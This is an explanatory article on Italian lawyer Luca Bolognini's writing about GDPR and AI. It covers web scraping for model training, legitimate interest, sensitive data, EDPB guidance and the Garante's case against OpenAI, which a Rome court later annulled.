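# Luca Bolognini on data protection law, AI training and web scraping

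## Who Luca Bolognini is and what the GDPR asks of an AI developer

Luca Bolognini is an Italian lawyer who specialises in data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. The main data protection law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and has no general exemption for companies that use such data to build artificial intelligence (AI). Developers who train AI models on text from the web therefore have to take the GDPR into account, because that text contains many names, opinions and life stories. Bolognini was writing about AI and data protection some years before ChatGPT appeared, and he has since put his name to joint texts on how Italian law applies to AI.

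### Career, books and clients

Bolognini has a law degree from Bologna and is a member of the Rome bar. From 2008 he led the Istituto Italiano per la Privacy e la Valorizzazione dei Dati, an institute whose name refers both to privacy and to getting value out of data. Federprivacy's *Programma Privacy Day Forum 2025* (2025), a conference programme, lists him as the institute's president in June 2025. *About Luca Bolognini*, a newer biography from the legal directory publisher Chambers, calls him president emeritus.

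The profile that Luca Bolognini's firm supplied to the Legal 500, a legal directory, lists seventeen volumes that he wrote, edited or contributed to. Several are practical reference works for lawyers. *Il Regolamento Privacy Europeo* (2016) was, according to the profile, the first Italian commentary on the GDPR. With Enrico Pelino he directed the *Codice della Disciplina Privacy* (2019, second edition 2024), a commentary on all of Italian privacy law. A 2024 volume with S. Zipponi covers health data. He has also written for journals, including a 2017 article on pseudonymisation, which replaces identifiers so that data can be linked to a person only by using information kept separately. In 2023 he and R. Imperiali became scientific directors of the IUS Privacy Portal, a legal publisher's website on privacy law.

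He is also a founding partner of ICT Legal Consulting, a firm of more than 80 professionals that advises organisations on complying with data law. According to Chambers, his own clients include major Italian and international companies. Because his clients need to keep using data, he has a reason to prefer interpretations of the GDPR that allow it, but his work also gives him a close view of which duties companies find hard to meet.

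### *Follia artificiale* and the 2019 slides

In 2018 Bolognini published a pamphlet on AI, *Follia artificiale* ("artificial madness"). The Diocesi di Cremona's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2019) reproduces an interview in which he explained it to the Catholic news agency AgenSIR. The title refers both to AI, which he wanted to look at as one might look at a disordered mind, and to the people who become disoriented when they deal with it. He argued that machines had been replacing human action for years, but that AI replaces thought, will and choice, and perhaps rules as well. He called an algorithm that makes decisions with real effects a norm that installs itself. The people subject to it cannot see how it works, and they do not know how much data about them it uses, including new data that earlier processing produced without their knowledge.

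He therefore predicted that protecting privacy would come to mean dealing with algorithms and automated decisions as well as securing data. He also predicted that data protection law would increasingly become the law of AI, because it governs the data AI uses.

Bolognini called the GDPR a first step and "not entirely adequate". He thought some of its principles could outlaw every kind of big-data analysis if authorities read them too rigidly. He considered a legal fundamentalism that blocks research and enterprise in advance as dangerous as the denial of privacy. He wanted firm legal limits that would still let European research keep up with the rest of the world, but admitted that he did not know how to achieve both.

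In the slide deck *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic systems, profiling & data protection*, Bolognini (2019) raised a question about each of the principles in Article 5 GDPR. These principles bind every controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data.

| Principle | What Article 5 requires | What Bolognini asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and fairness | Deal fairly and openly with the people concerned | Deep learning, secret algorithms, newly generated data |
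| Purpose limitation | Collect for specified purposes and do nothing incompatible with them | The variety of data and sources |
| Data minimisation | Keep to what the purpose needs | Massive volume |
| Accuracy | Correct or erase wrong data without delay | The speed of processing and results |
| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than necessary | Machine learning |
| Accountability | Be able to demonstrate compliance | Algorithms that write code and decide autonomously |

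The entries are terse. On storage he wrote only "what about machine learning?", presumably because a system keeps using what it learned from personal data after the data should be deleted. The slide omits two parts of Article 5, security (which he elsewhere treated as too narrow a focus) and lawfulness (the requirement that each use of personal data have a legal basis). The omission of lawfulness looks odd now. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), whose Italian chapter comes from Bolognini's firm, lists the lawful basis for training among the main concerns of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in its generative AI cases.

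He did raise the larger worry that thousands of startups and university spin-offs might be outlaws. In reply, the slides quote Recital 4 of the GDPR, under which data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including the freedom to conduct a business. Recitals are the preamble to an EU law. They help courts interpret its articles but cannot override them, so Recital 4 supports a proportionate reading of "minimisation" but does not specify how much data is too much.

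Article 35 GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing. Bolognini objected to assessments that cover only information security. He wrote that some processing could be lawful and secure "but, still, not safe", because the risk to people lies in the nature of the processing.

The slides also describe a change in the data subject, the person the data is about. As he saw it, the GDPR assumes someone who interacts with the controller and can therefore read a notice and give or refuse consent. Connected devices capture passers-by who neither read a notice nor make a choice about consent. He had sensors in mind, but a person whose old forum post ends up in a training set is in much the same position.

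Bolognini called for the "rule of human law by default". Under this principle, no public law should come from an algorithm, and every AI system should have an off switch and at least one human administrator, who must answer to the law. In the Diocesi di Cremona interview, he rejected legal personality for robots as a grave error.

### What he has signed since ChatGPT

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. A search for Bolognini's publications from 2023 to 2026 found only joint texts on ChatGPT, model training or web scraping (the automated, large-scale collection of content from websites). An article or interview under his name alone may exist, but the search didn't find one.

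The main ones are chapters on Italy in a yearly guide for practitioners. Bolognini co-wrote those in the 2024 and 2025 editions with three colleagues from the firm, Paolo Balboni, Davide Baldini and Nicolò Maria Salvi. In *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025) considered existing GDPR duties suitable for protecting people when AI tools are used, and singled out transparency, impact assessments and the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. In a companion chapter, Balboni and colleagues described a Garante inquiry into scraping for AI training. The 2026 edition credits only the firm.

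Bolognini did not necessarily change his mind between the 2019 interview and the 2025 sentence, though the contrast suggests he did. In 2019 he was complaining about rigid readings of the Article 5 principles, whereas the 2025 text concerns a few specific duties. Four people also signed that text, in a guide meant to describe the law to practitioners.

*Proposals for improving the Digital Omnibus*, a paper from February 2026, is closer to the older complaint. It responds to the European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, and draws on a discussion that the Institute held in Rome. It calls for a more "functional" notion of minimisation, longer storage for lawful secondary purposes and a different approach to accuracy in AI outputs that evaluate people. Minimisation, storage limitation and accuracy were all on Bolognini's slide in 2019. The resemblance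 is evidence of how people around the Institute think, but it isn't enough to attribute the proposals to him.

### Where personal data enter a model

Suppose a developer copies several million posts from a public health forum to train a language model. Many posts carry the writer's name. One woman describes her diabetes, and a man describes his brother's depression.

Personal data come in at five points:

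1. **Collection.** A program visits the forum's pages and copies them. The GDPR counts collection and storage as processing in themselves, so the developer's duties begin here, before any training.
2. **Preparation.** The developer discards duplicates and spam, and may strip out names or whole categories of post. Staff or contractors may read samples.
3. **Training.** Software adjusts the model's numerical parameters, over and over, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The result is not a filing cabinet of posts, although models can memorise some passages and reproduce them. Lawyers disagree about when the parameters themselves count as personal data.
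4. **Output.** A user asks the finished model about the man's brother. The answer may repeat the post or invent an illness he never had, and either way it is about an identifiable person.
5. **Reuse of prompts.** Users type in their own details, or other people's. If the provider keeps the conversations to train its next model, the cycle starts again, this time with people whom the provider can at least reach directly.

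The developer is a controller because it chose to build the model and which sites to copy. The forum's operator is also a controller because it published the posts; the Garante Privacy's *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024) treats website operators in general the same way. A hospital that later uses the model for its own purposes becomes the controller of that use. A cloud company that only runs computing on the developer's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties. The GDPR also applies to a controller outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

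The EU also has an AI Act, and Italy has had its own AI law since 2025. As Chambers points out, both defer to data protection law and leave its content unchanged.

### Legal bases and sensitive data

Any processing of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR:

- the data subject's consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous;
- necessity for a contract with the data subject, or for steps they request before entering one;
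- a legal obligation on the controller;
- the vital interests of the data subject or of somebody else;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them.

A post that anyone can read is still personal data, and whoever copies it needs their own legal basis, because public availability is not one. Much of the dispute over AI training concerns the last basis on the list, legitimate interest, which requires the controller to weigh its interest against the rights of the people affected, with particular care where they are children. The controller makes this assessment first, but an authority or a court may overrule it.

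Health details fall under Article 9, which prohibits processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. These are data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data revealing race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the data subject has "manifestly made public", medical care, and scientific research under legal safeguards, but not legitimate interest. A controller of health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

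### What data subjects can demand

The forum's users have rights against every controller that holds their data. Controllers must tell them what is happening to their data, and Article 14 extends this duty to controllers that got the data from another source, as scrapers do. Users can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. In certain cases set out in the GDPR, they can have the data erased, or have its use restricted, for instance while a dispute over its accuracy lasts. They can also complain to a data protection authority.

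Other rights depend on which legal basis the developer chooses. People can withdraw consent only where the developer relies on it. They can take their data elsewhere in a usable format only where the basis is consent or contract, and they can object where it is legitimate interest or a public task.

Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. This right matters more to a bank or insurer using a finished model than to the company that trained it.

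### The Garante and the EDPB

Parliament elects the Garante's four board members for seven-year terms. The authority can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand documents, inspect premises and access databases. If it suspects a breach, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to send a written defence and may ask for a hearing. The board can then order changes, restrict or ban the processing, and impose a fine. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to L'Indipendente's *Il Garante della Privacy dispone il blocco immediato di ChatGPT in Italia* (2023). In urgent cases the Garante can act before completing these steps, as it did in March 2023 when it restricted OpenAI's use of Italian users' data. It later offered to suspend the restriction if the company took set measures by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* statement.

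A company can challenge a decision in the ordinary courts within 30 days, or 60 if it is based abroad, and ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. A Rome court annulled the sanction that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI in 2024, according to ANCI Marche (2026), a regional association of Italian municipalities.

If a company has its main EU establishment in another member state, that state's authority normally leads on cross-border cases. Differences between national authorities therefore matter, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, exists largely to narrow them. It issues guidelines and opinions and can settle disputes between authorities with a binding decision, but it does not inspect or fine companies. *Parere 28/2024 su taluni aspetti relativi alla protezione dei dati*, adopted on 17 December 2024, is the EDPB's opinion on personal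 data in AI models. Such an opinion is not legislation and a court may depart from it, but national authorities helped to write it and a developer can expect them to apply it.

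## Web scraping: the duties of websites and of those who collect the data

When a scraper copies a health forum, both the operator that published the posts and the developer that collects them have duties under the GDPR. The Garante began with the operators. According to its official notice, *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, the authority decided on 21 December 2023 to open a fact-finding inquiry into what websites and platforms were doing, or could do, about the mass collection of personal data for training generative AI. In *Italy Trends and Developments*, their chapter in the Chambers guide, Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025) date the launch to 22 November 2023. They add that the inquiry covered public and private controllers that had a base in Italy or offered services there and left personal data freely accessible online.

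### What the Garante suggested to websites

The inquiry led to an information note, which the Garante adopted in its *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024). According to the note, anyone who puts personal data online must do so for a specific purpose, normally something other than supplying training data. A town council may publish names because the law requires transparency, and a newspaper may do so to report the news. Each website operator should therefore judge whether scraping for AI would be incompatible with its own reasons for publishing, and whether a countermeasure is worth the cost. The Garante made clear that the countermeasures are not mandatory and that scrapers keep all their own duties, including the duty to find a legal basis.

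The note does not cover scraping that exploits security flaws, against which Article 32 GDPR requires protection. The Garante cited the Irish authority's November 2022 decision against Meta, whose poorly configured search and contact-import tools had let outsiders scrape data on about 533 million Facebook users.

For ordinary scraping, the Garante Privacy note contains four suggestions, and the authority concedes that none of them can stop scraping completely.

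An operator can take data out of public view by restricting it to registered users. But registration involves collecting data about readers, and the Garante warns operators not to ask for more than they need. It cites a Finnish decision against a retailer that made customers open an account for a single purchase. Registration would also make a health forum harder for other people with the same illness to find, and a determined scraper can register too.

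A website operator can forbid scraping in its terms of service, as YouTube does, and sue for breach of contract. The Garante values such terms mainly as a deterrent, because the operator can sue only after the scraping has happened. To sue, the operator has to find out who copied the pages, and a scraper that never accepted the terms may deny that a contract exists.

A website operator can monitor traffic for abnormal patterns, such as one IP address requesting thousands of pages an hour, and cap the number of requests. Scrapers can stay under the cap by working slowly or spreading requests over many addresses.

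Website operators can use a CAPTCHA, a test designed to let people through and stop bots. They can also keep changing the code of their pages to make the data harder for scrapers to find. They can put phone numbers and email addresses inside images, but scrapers can still read these with text-recognition software, and ordinary visitors can no longer copy the text. Operators can also block bots by the name each gives when it visits, but a bot can give a false name or none.

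The Garante spends longest on robots.txt, a text file in which an operator lists which bots may visit which parts of a site. The file dates from 1994 and was originally used to guide search engines. An operator can now use it to refuse bots whose developers say they collect training data, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. In 2024 the Garante saw little beyond an ethical commitment to make a scraper obey the file. Developers also draw on general collections such as Common Crawl's, an American non-profit with its own bot, so a site that blocks only GPTBot may still end up in a training set. Some developers had also not explained what their bots were for, and the Garante gave Anthropic's ClaudeBot as an example.

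### Whether privacy, copyright and AI law converge

Balboni and colleagues correctly stress that the Garante's decision does not make the measures mandatory and that each controller must weigh them for itself, taking account of available technology and cost. Operators still cannot ignore the issue, since the Garante also reminds them of their duties of purpose limitation, minimisation and confidentiality.

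The four authors conclude that data protection, intellectual property and AI regulation are increasingly converging on scraping. They note that the draft code of practice under the AI Act also relied on robots.txt, and that anti-scraping terms fit Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive, which allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of material) unless the rights holder has opted out.

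This claim holds up for tools, because one line in robots.txt can both express a copyright opt-out and signal that people on the site don't expect scraping. But the opt-out belongs to whoever holds the rights in a text, while the GDPR protects the people the text describes, who may not be the rights holder. The man who posted about his brother's depression may own the copyright in his post, but the health data in it are about his brother, who has no rights in the post to reserve.

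Article 4 allows a developer with lawful access to mine a text unless the rights holder has opted out, whereas the GDPR requires the developer to have a legal basis whether or not anyone has objected.

### The warning to GEDI

The authors' next example shows how far the two laws can diverge. In September 2024, GEDI, the publisher of *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Semeraro, in *Italian watchdog warns publisher GEDI against sharing data with OpenAI*, reported for Reuters that ChatGPT users would get attributed quotations and links, and that GEDI's journalism could help improve OpenAI's products. GEDI wanted to share its archive, but the Garante objected in order to protect the people in the articles, because newspaper archives "contain the stories of millions of people", including extremely sensitive details.

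Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation into agreements between GEDI Gruppo Editoriale* dates the Garante's warning to 27 November 2024. It reports that GEDI relied on legitimate interest, which the Garante considered insufficient for this processing. The authority also criticised the impact assessment, the information given to the public and the means of exercising rights. According to Tech Monitor, GEDI replied that the project had not started and that OpenAI had received no content.

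Balboni and colleagues describe the warning more mildly, as a reminder that any disclosure must comply with the GDPR and respect each person's right to object. If the Garante doubted the legal basis itself, as MLex also reported, an opt-out would not have been enough.

In the authors' view, these initiatives show that the Garante is willing and able to become a leading European regulator of AI in matters of data protection. The timing supports the claim about willingness, since the note came out two years before any EDPB guidelines on scraping. In its July 2026 review of the past year, the Garante (2026) also gave particular prominence to its preventive work on scraping. Its ability to lead is less certain because, according to the same chapter, responsibility for further cases against OpenAI passed to the Irish authority once the company set up its EU headquarters in Ireland. The Rome court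 annulled the OpenAI sanction after the chapter was written.

### The EDPB's draft rules for scrapers

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026, give detailed guidance to those who collect the data. The guidelines apply to private organisations that scrape the web for generative AI, hire someone to do it, or reuse a dataset that somebody else scraped. A developer that hires a scraper and gives it documented instructions is generally the controller. A developer that acquires a ready-made dataset is responsible for its own use of the data, while the scraper is responsible for the collection.

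The consultation closed on 30 October, but the EDPB's consultation page still listed only version 1.0 on 17 November, so the details may change. In the opinion piece *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, considered major changes unlikely. The underlying law may also change. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October.

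A web and news search for Bolognini's name found no comment by him on the guidelines. The search did not cover submissions by his firm or the Institute, so either may have responded.

### Choosing sources and filtering the data

The EDPB accepts that minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data, only the use of personal data that the purpose doesn't need. That partly answers Bolognini's 2019 question about "massive volume". The developer must make the assessment before it starts scraping, and the EDPB lists six steps:

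- consider synthetic (artificially generated) data instead of personal data;
- define precise criteria for what to collect;
- map and record the data involved;
- filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions or locations;
- leave out sites that by their nature contain such data or data about vulnerable people, for example social networks used mainly by minors;
- leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures.

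During and after collection, the developer should run filters that recognise data by their format, such as phone or social security numbers. Where feasible, it should also replace personal data with synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise them. On the forum, a format filter would catch a phone number but miss a sentence about a brother who hasn't left his room since March, which reveals far more but has no fixed format.

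The EDPB recommends that developers keep data accurate by using reliable sources such as government registers, recording when they scraped each item, and checking formats and random samples. This advice suits company profiles better than forum posts. A developer can check that a phone number has the right number of digits, but has no practical way to check a post saying that someone's brother is depressed. The EDPB also applies the accuracy principle to personal data in a model's output, so the problem continues after training.

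### Telling the people concerned

The duty to inform people under Article 14 GDPR does not apply where telling each of them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer must weigh that effort against how not being told would affect people, looking at the dataset as a whole. Relevant factors are the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The EDPB warns that developers should not use the exception routinely outside archiving, research and statistics.

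Two of its examples show how the duty to contact people individually varies. In one, a developer collects twenty years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, about thousands or millions of people, and need not contact them individually. In the other, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must write to each of them.

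The health forum falls between the two examples. It resembles the first in scale, but the developer in that example leaves out pages where people are directly identifiable, and many of the forum's posts carry the writer's name. A developer that keeps the names has a weaker claim to the exception. Whether or not it keeps them, it probably has no way to contact the man's brother.

Even when the exception applies, the developer must publish a notice. The notice should cover the categories of data, the purpose and legal basis, people's rights, the characteristics of the crawler and as complete a list of sources as possible. The EDPB considers it good practice to include a searchable list of web addresses with collection dates. The brother could use that list to find out that the developer had scraped the forum, but only if he already suspected that he appeared there.

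### The weight of robots.txt and login walls

The draft gives robots.txt more legal weight than the Garante's note did. The EDPB tells developers to exclude sites that use the file, or a CAPTCHA, to oppose scraping, but it is unclear how firm this is. In the body of the text, developers "should" exclude these sites, while the executive summary lists exclusion among several measures they "could" take. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, calls the exclusion a recommendation.

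A website's robots.txt file also affects what people can reasonably expect, which matters when a developer relies on legitimate interest. Forum members can reasonably expect a developer to copy their posts for AI training if the forum is open, does not block bots and warns them about scraping, but not if it blocks bots and tells them that it does not allow AI training. The absence of a robots.txt file never amounts to consent.

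Login walls work in a similar way. The EDPB lists excluding content that requires a login among the measures that can reduce the impact on people and so support the developer's case. The registration area that the Garante suggested in 2024 therefore has some legal value even when a scraper could get past it. A developer that opened an account to copy the forum would find it harder to defend itself.

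Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects to turning a rudimentary web standard, robots.txt, into a legal barrier, and predicts accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping services and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it identifies a real mismatch. The site operator writes the file, and members may want something else. A site may have no such file even though some members fear scraping, or block bots even though some would welcome it.

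EPIC, an American privacy organisation, considers the draft too lenient. It argues that AI developers can almost never lawfully use scraped data for training, and criticises the EDPB for leaving out data brokers that scrape for purposes other than AI training. Developers who buy from these brokers fall under the guidelines, but by then the brokers have already collected the data, perhaps without taking any of the six steps.

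### Sensitive data

A scraper often cannot tell whether a page contains health data or political opinions until it has copied the page. A strict reading of Article 9 would make many large scrapes unlawful from the start, since some sensitive data will get through almost any filter. The EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about search engines, for a solution. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when a person asks it to remove a link.

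The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to AI training if four conditions hold:

1. The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
2. The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and has no intention of doing so.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the material contains such data, and so to keep them out.
4. The developer takes all the measures within its power to prevent their spread.

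To meet the last condition, the developer must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them, test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, and monitor the model's answers after release.

The comparison with search engines can be challenged because a search engine can remove a link, whereas the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the board with unusual candour about this limit. The Digital Omnibus could make the comparison unnecessary because, according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, it would create an explicit legal basis for leftover sensitive data, subject to safeguards.

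The developer in the forum example would struggle to meet the four conditions. It chose a health forum, so it can hardly call the health data incidental or say that it couldn't have known about them. It would need one of the exceptions in Article 9. The woman who described her own diabetes, under her own name and on an open page, may have "manifestly made public" that information, but the man's brother made nothing public. Under the draft, leaving out the forum is safer unless the developer can reliably separate posts like hers from posts like the man's. A developer that scrapes recipe sites and picks up an occasional mention of diabetes has a better case if it takes the required measures.

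## Legitimate interest as the basis for training, and people's rights over models

Even a developer that keeps health data out of its training set needs a legal basis for using the remaining personal data. It can't realistically get consent from millions of strangers and has no contract with them, so it usually has to rely on legitimate interest. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German article on the reform of EU data law, AI providers already do this often, although lawyers dispute whether they may. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB how a developer could show that this basis was appropriate. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

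### The three-step test

The GDPR does not rank the six legal bases, so a developer may choose legitimate interest without first seeking consent. The developer must then pass a three-step test, and it cannot rely on legitimate interest if it fails any step.

A developer first needs a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Most commercial developers should be able to meet this requirement. The EDPB accepts that building a chatbot to assist users or detecting fraud may qualify.

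The processing must also be necessary for that interest. This means that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive alternative is reasonably available and just as effective. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the purpose, the developer may not use personal data. Authorities should examine closely whether the amount of data is proportionate.

The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The balance depends on what the data reveal, how many people are affected, whether they include children, and what could happen to them, from identity theft to discrimination at work. The EDPB also counts self-censorship as a harm, because people may start to hold back if they feel that anything they post may end up in a training set. Benefits to the same people, such as better access to healthcare, count in the developer's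 favour.

This balance depends heavily on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB looks at whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether people have any relationship with the developer, and whether they know that the data are online. A developer can't create an expectation just by mentioning training in its privacy policy.

If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards to reduce the impact on people. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Deleting bank details that the model never needed is ordinary minimisation and earns no extra credit. The EDPB's examples of additional measures include:

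- replacing names and email addresses in the training set with false ones;
- leaving time between collection and training, so that people can exercise their rights;
- letting people opt out without giving a reason;
- erasing data on request even where the GDPR gives no right to erasure;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data;
- for scrapers, keeping a list on which people can object to collection from particular sites.

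Even together, these do not guarantee success, because authorities assess each case separately. That flexibility makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but developers cannot be sure their choice will be upheld until an authority or court has examined it. The draft Guidelines 03/2026 add detail for scrapers, but authorities still need to assess each case.

### The forum example with and without safeguards

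Suppose the developer copies the whole health forum for "future AI products", ignores its robots.txt file, keeps the names and tells nobody. The developer may fail at the first step because the purpose is so vague. It almost certainly fails at the second, since a model can learn how people describe symptoms without learning who wrote each post. Several facts also weigh against the developer in the balancing test. The data are intimate, the members were writing to one another, the site had refused bots, and the man's brother doesn't know that the post about his depression exists.

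Now suppose the developer wants to build an assistant that explains medical language to patients, and the forum allows bots and warns its members about AI training. The developer replaces the names, announces the collection and waits three months before training. It also removes the data of anyone who asks and blocks answers about private individuals.

The developer's interest is now clear. Necessity depends on whether it can show that licensed medical texts or synthetic posts would work less well, which is plausible because patients describe illness differently from doctors. On the balancing test, the developer has a reasonable case for using the woman's post about her diabetes, since she could have read the warning and opted out. Its case for using what was posted about the brother is still poor, because he had no warning and no practical chance to object, and a false name won't hide him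 if the rest of the post makes clear whose brother he is. The developer would do better to remove posts about relatives.

The health data would still need an Article 9 exception, so the safeguards help most with the forum's other personal data, such as members' jobs, towns and family arrangements.

### If the training was unlawful

If a developer had no valid legal basis for training, an authority can impose fines and restrictions and can also order the developer to erase the data concerned. If the developer can't erase only part of the dataset, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, as long as this is proportionate. The authority may take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead.

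The effect of earlier illegality on later use depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. If the same developer runs it and personal data remain, the EDPB gives no automatic answer. If the developer again relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the earlier illegality counts against it.

A hospital that adopts another company's model has to make its own appropriate checks, and can't excuse itself by saying that the other company did the training. It should ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and check more thoroughly where the risks to people are greater.

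If the developer can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the earlier unlawful training does not make it unlawful. A company could therefore scrape unlawfully, anonymise the model and hope to keep the product. The EDPB's safeguard is that authorities can still act on the original training, but this works only if they discover it and are willing to use their strongest powers.

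Italian law may be stricter. The EDPB points to Article 2-*decies* of the Italian Data Protection Code, which bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. The board does not work out what that would mean for a model trained on such data.

### The OpenAI case

The best-known Italian test of these rules began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Garante privacy recounts in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that it then opened an investigation, which extended beyond the bug to the data OpenAI had used for training.

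After restricting the service on 30 March, the Garante set nine conditions on 11 April for suspending the restriction. OpenAI had to tell people how it used their data for training, including those who had never used ChatGPT, and give them a way to object. It had to correct false data about people or, where that was technically impossible, erase the data. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to choose between consent and legitimate interest, and it chose legitimate interest.

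The last condition was an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. OpenAI's chief technology officer gave a newspaper interview and the company bought space in two newspapers, but it had not agreed the content with the Garante.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for three linked infringements concerning the legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68 million was for the campaign, and €320,000 was for failing to report the bug to the Italian authority. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

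On legal basis, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified one for training by the time it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI completed the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment on 24 February 2023. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered the service, but the Garante replied that this depends on the provider's intention to offer a service. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis, and sent that question to the Irish authority.

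OpenAI gained a recognised EU establishment in Ireland on 15 February 2024, so the Garante kept the infringements it considered complete by that date and passed on those it considered still under way.

The Tribunale di Roma, Rome's court of first instance, rejected this division on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision. It held that the Garante had lost competence when the Irish establishment was recognised, and should have transferred the whole case immediately. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante argued that this opinion covered only continuing infringements. The judge replied that the EDPB had written "mainly" rather than "only", and added that nobody should have to examine the merits of a case to find out which authority may hear it.

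That rule is easier to apply than the Garante's, but it lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by setting up a genuine establishment in another member state.

OpenAI had raised ten grounds, and the judge decided only the first. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis, had informed people properly or deserved a fine of that size. The ruling therefore does not approve legitimate interest as a basis for training or clear OpenAI of the alleged infringements. Under Italian procedure, the parties cannot bring an ordinary appeal against such a judgment, but they can challenge it before the Court of Cassation on points of law.

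### What Bolognini and his co-authors made of it

Before the annulment, Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues concluded that the Garante's intervention highlighted the GDPR's "potential to regulate specific aspects of generative AI". Their summary of the decision mistakenly lists a violation of the accuracy principle among the infringements behind the fine, on the ground that ChatGPT often gives incorrect information about individuals.

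The Garante had alleged this violation but did not establish it. It considered the problem still unresolved in February 2024 and sent it to Ireland. The four authors also leave out the unreported bug, but they introduce their list with "including", so it may not be meant to be complete.

The mistake about accuracy matters more because language models can invent facts about people. A lawyer who relied on the chapter would think the Garante had already fined a company for this, and might give clients wrong advice about their chatbots.

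After the annulment, the fine and the second campaign no longer support the authors' conclusion, but that conclusion was modest and still largely holds. The judge did not question whether the GDPR can govern AI training. The measures of 2023 are better evidence because OpenAI told the Garante that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the authority intervened. The judge also noted that a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures when another country's authority leads the case. The GDPR limits these measures to three months, so the Garante could act quickly again but could not settle such a case alone.

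### What people can demand before and after training

The 2023 conditions gave people ways to object, correct and erase. How much these rights achieve depends heavily on when someone uses them.

| Right | Before training | In the trained model | At the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | The developer leaves the person's data out | It can exclude the data from future training, but the model may keep what it learned | A filter can block answers about the person |
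| Erasure | The developer deletes the text | It may have to retrain the model or try "unlearning" techniques | A filter can hide the data without removing them from the model |
| Rectification | The developer corrects or removes the text | Further training may correct the error | A filter can suppress the false answer |
| Access | The developer searches the dataset and supplies a copy | The model has no readable file on each person | The person can see what the model answers, but not everything it might answer |

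Under Article 21 GDPR, a person who objects must give grounds relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests. An unconditional opt-out goes further than Article 21 requires, so the EDPB counts it as an additional safeguard. To use either, people have to know about the training in time, and people whose data was scraped often don't.

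OpenAI told the Garante privacy how it handles requests after training. When someone asks for erasure, it stops ChatGPT from returning the data and filters the data out of training for future models. When someone reports an error, it tries to correct the model with further training. If that fails, it blocks the information.

Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells an employer that a man's brother has been in hospital for depression. Blocking the answer protects the brother from the immediate harm but doesn't give him the correction he asked for. If he is a public figure with a common name, a crude filter might also suppress accurate answers about him or other people.

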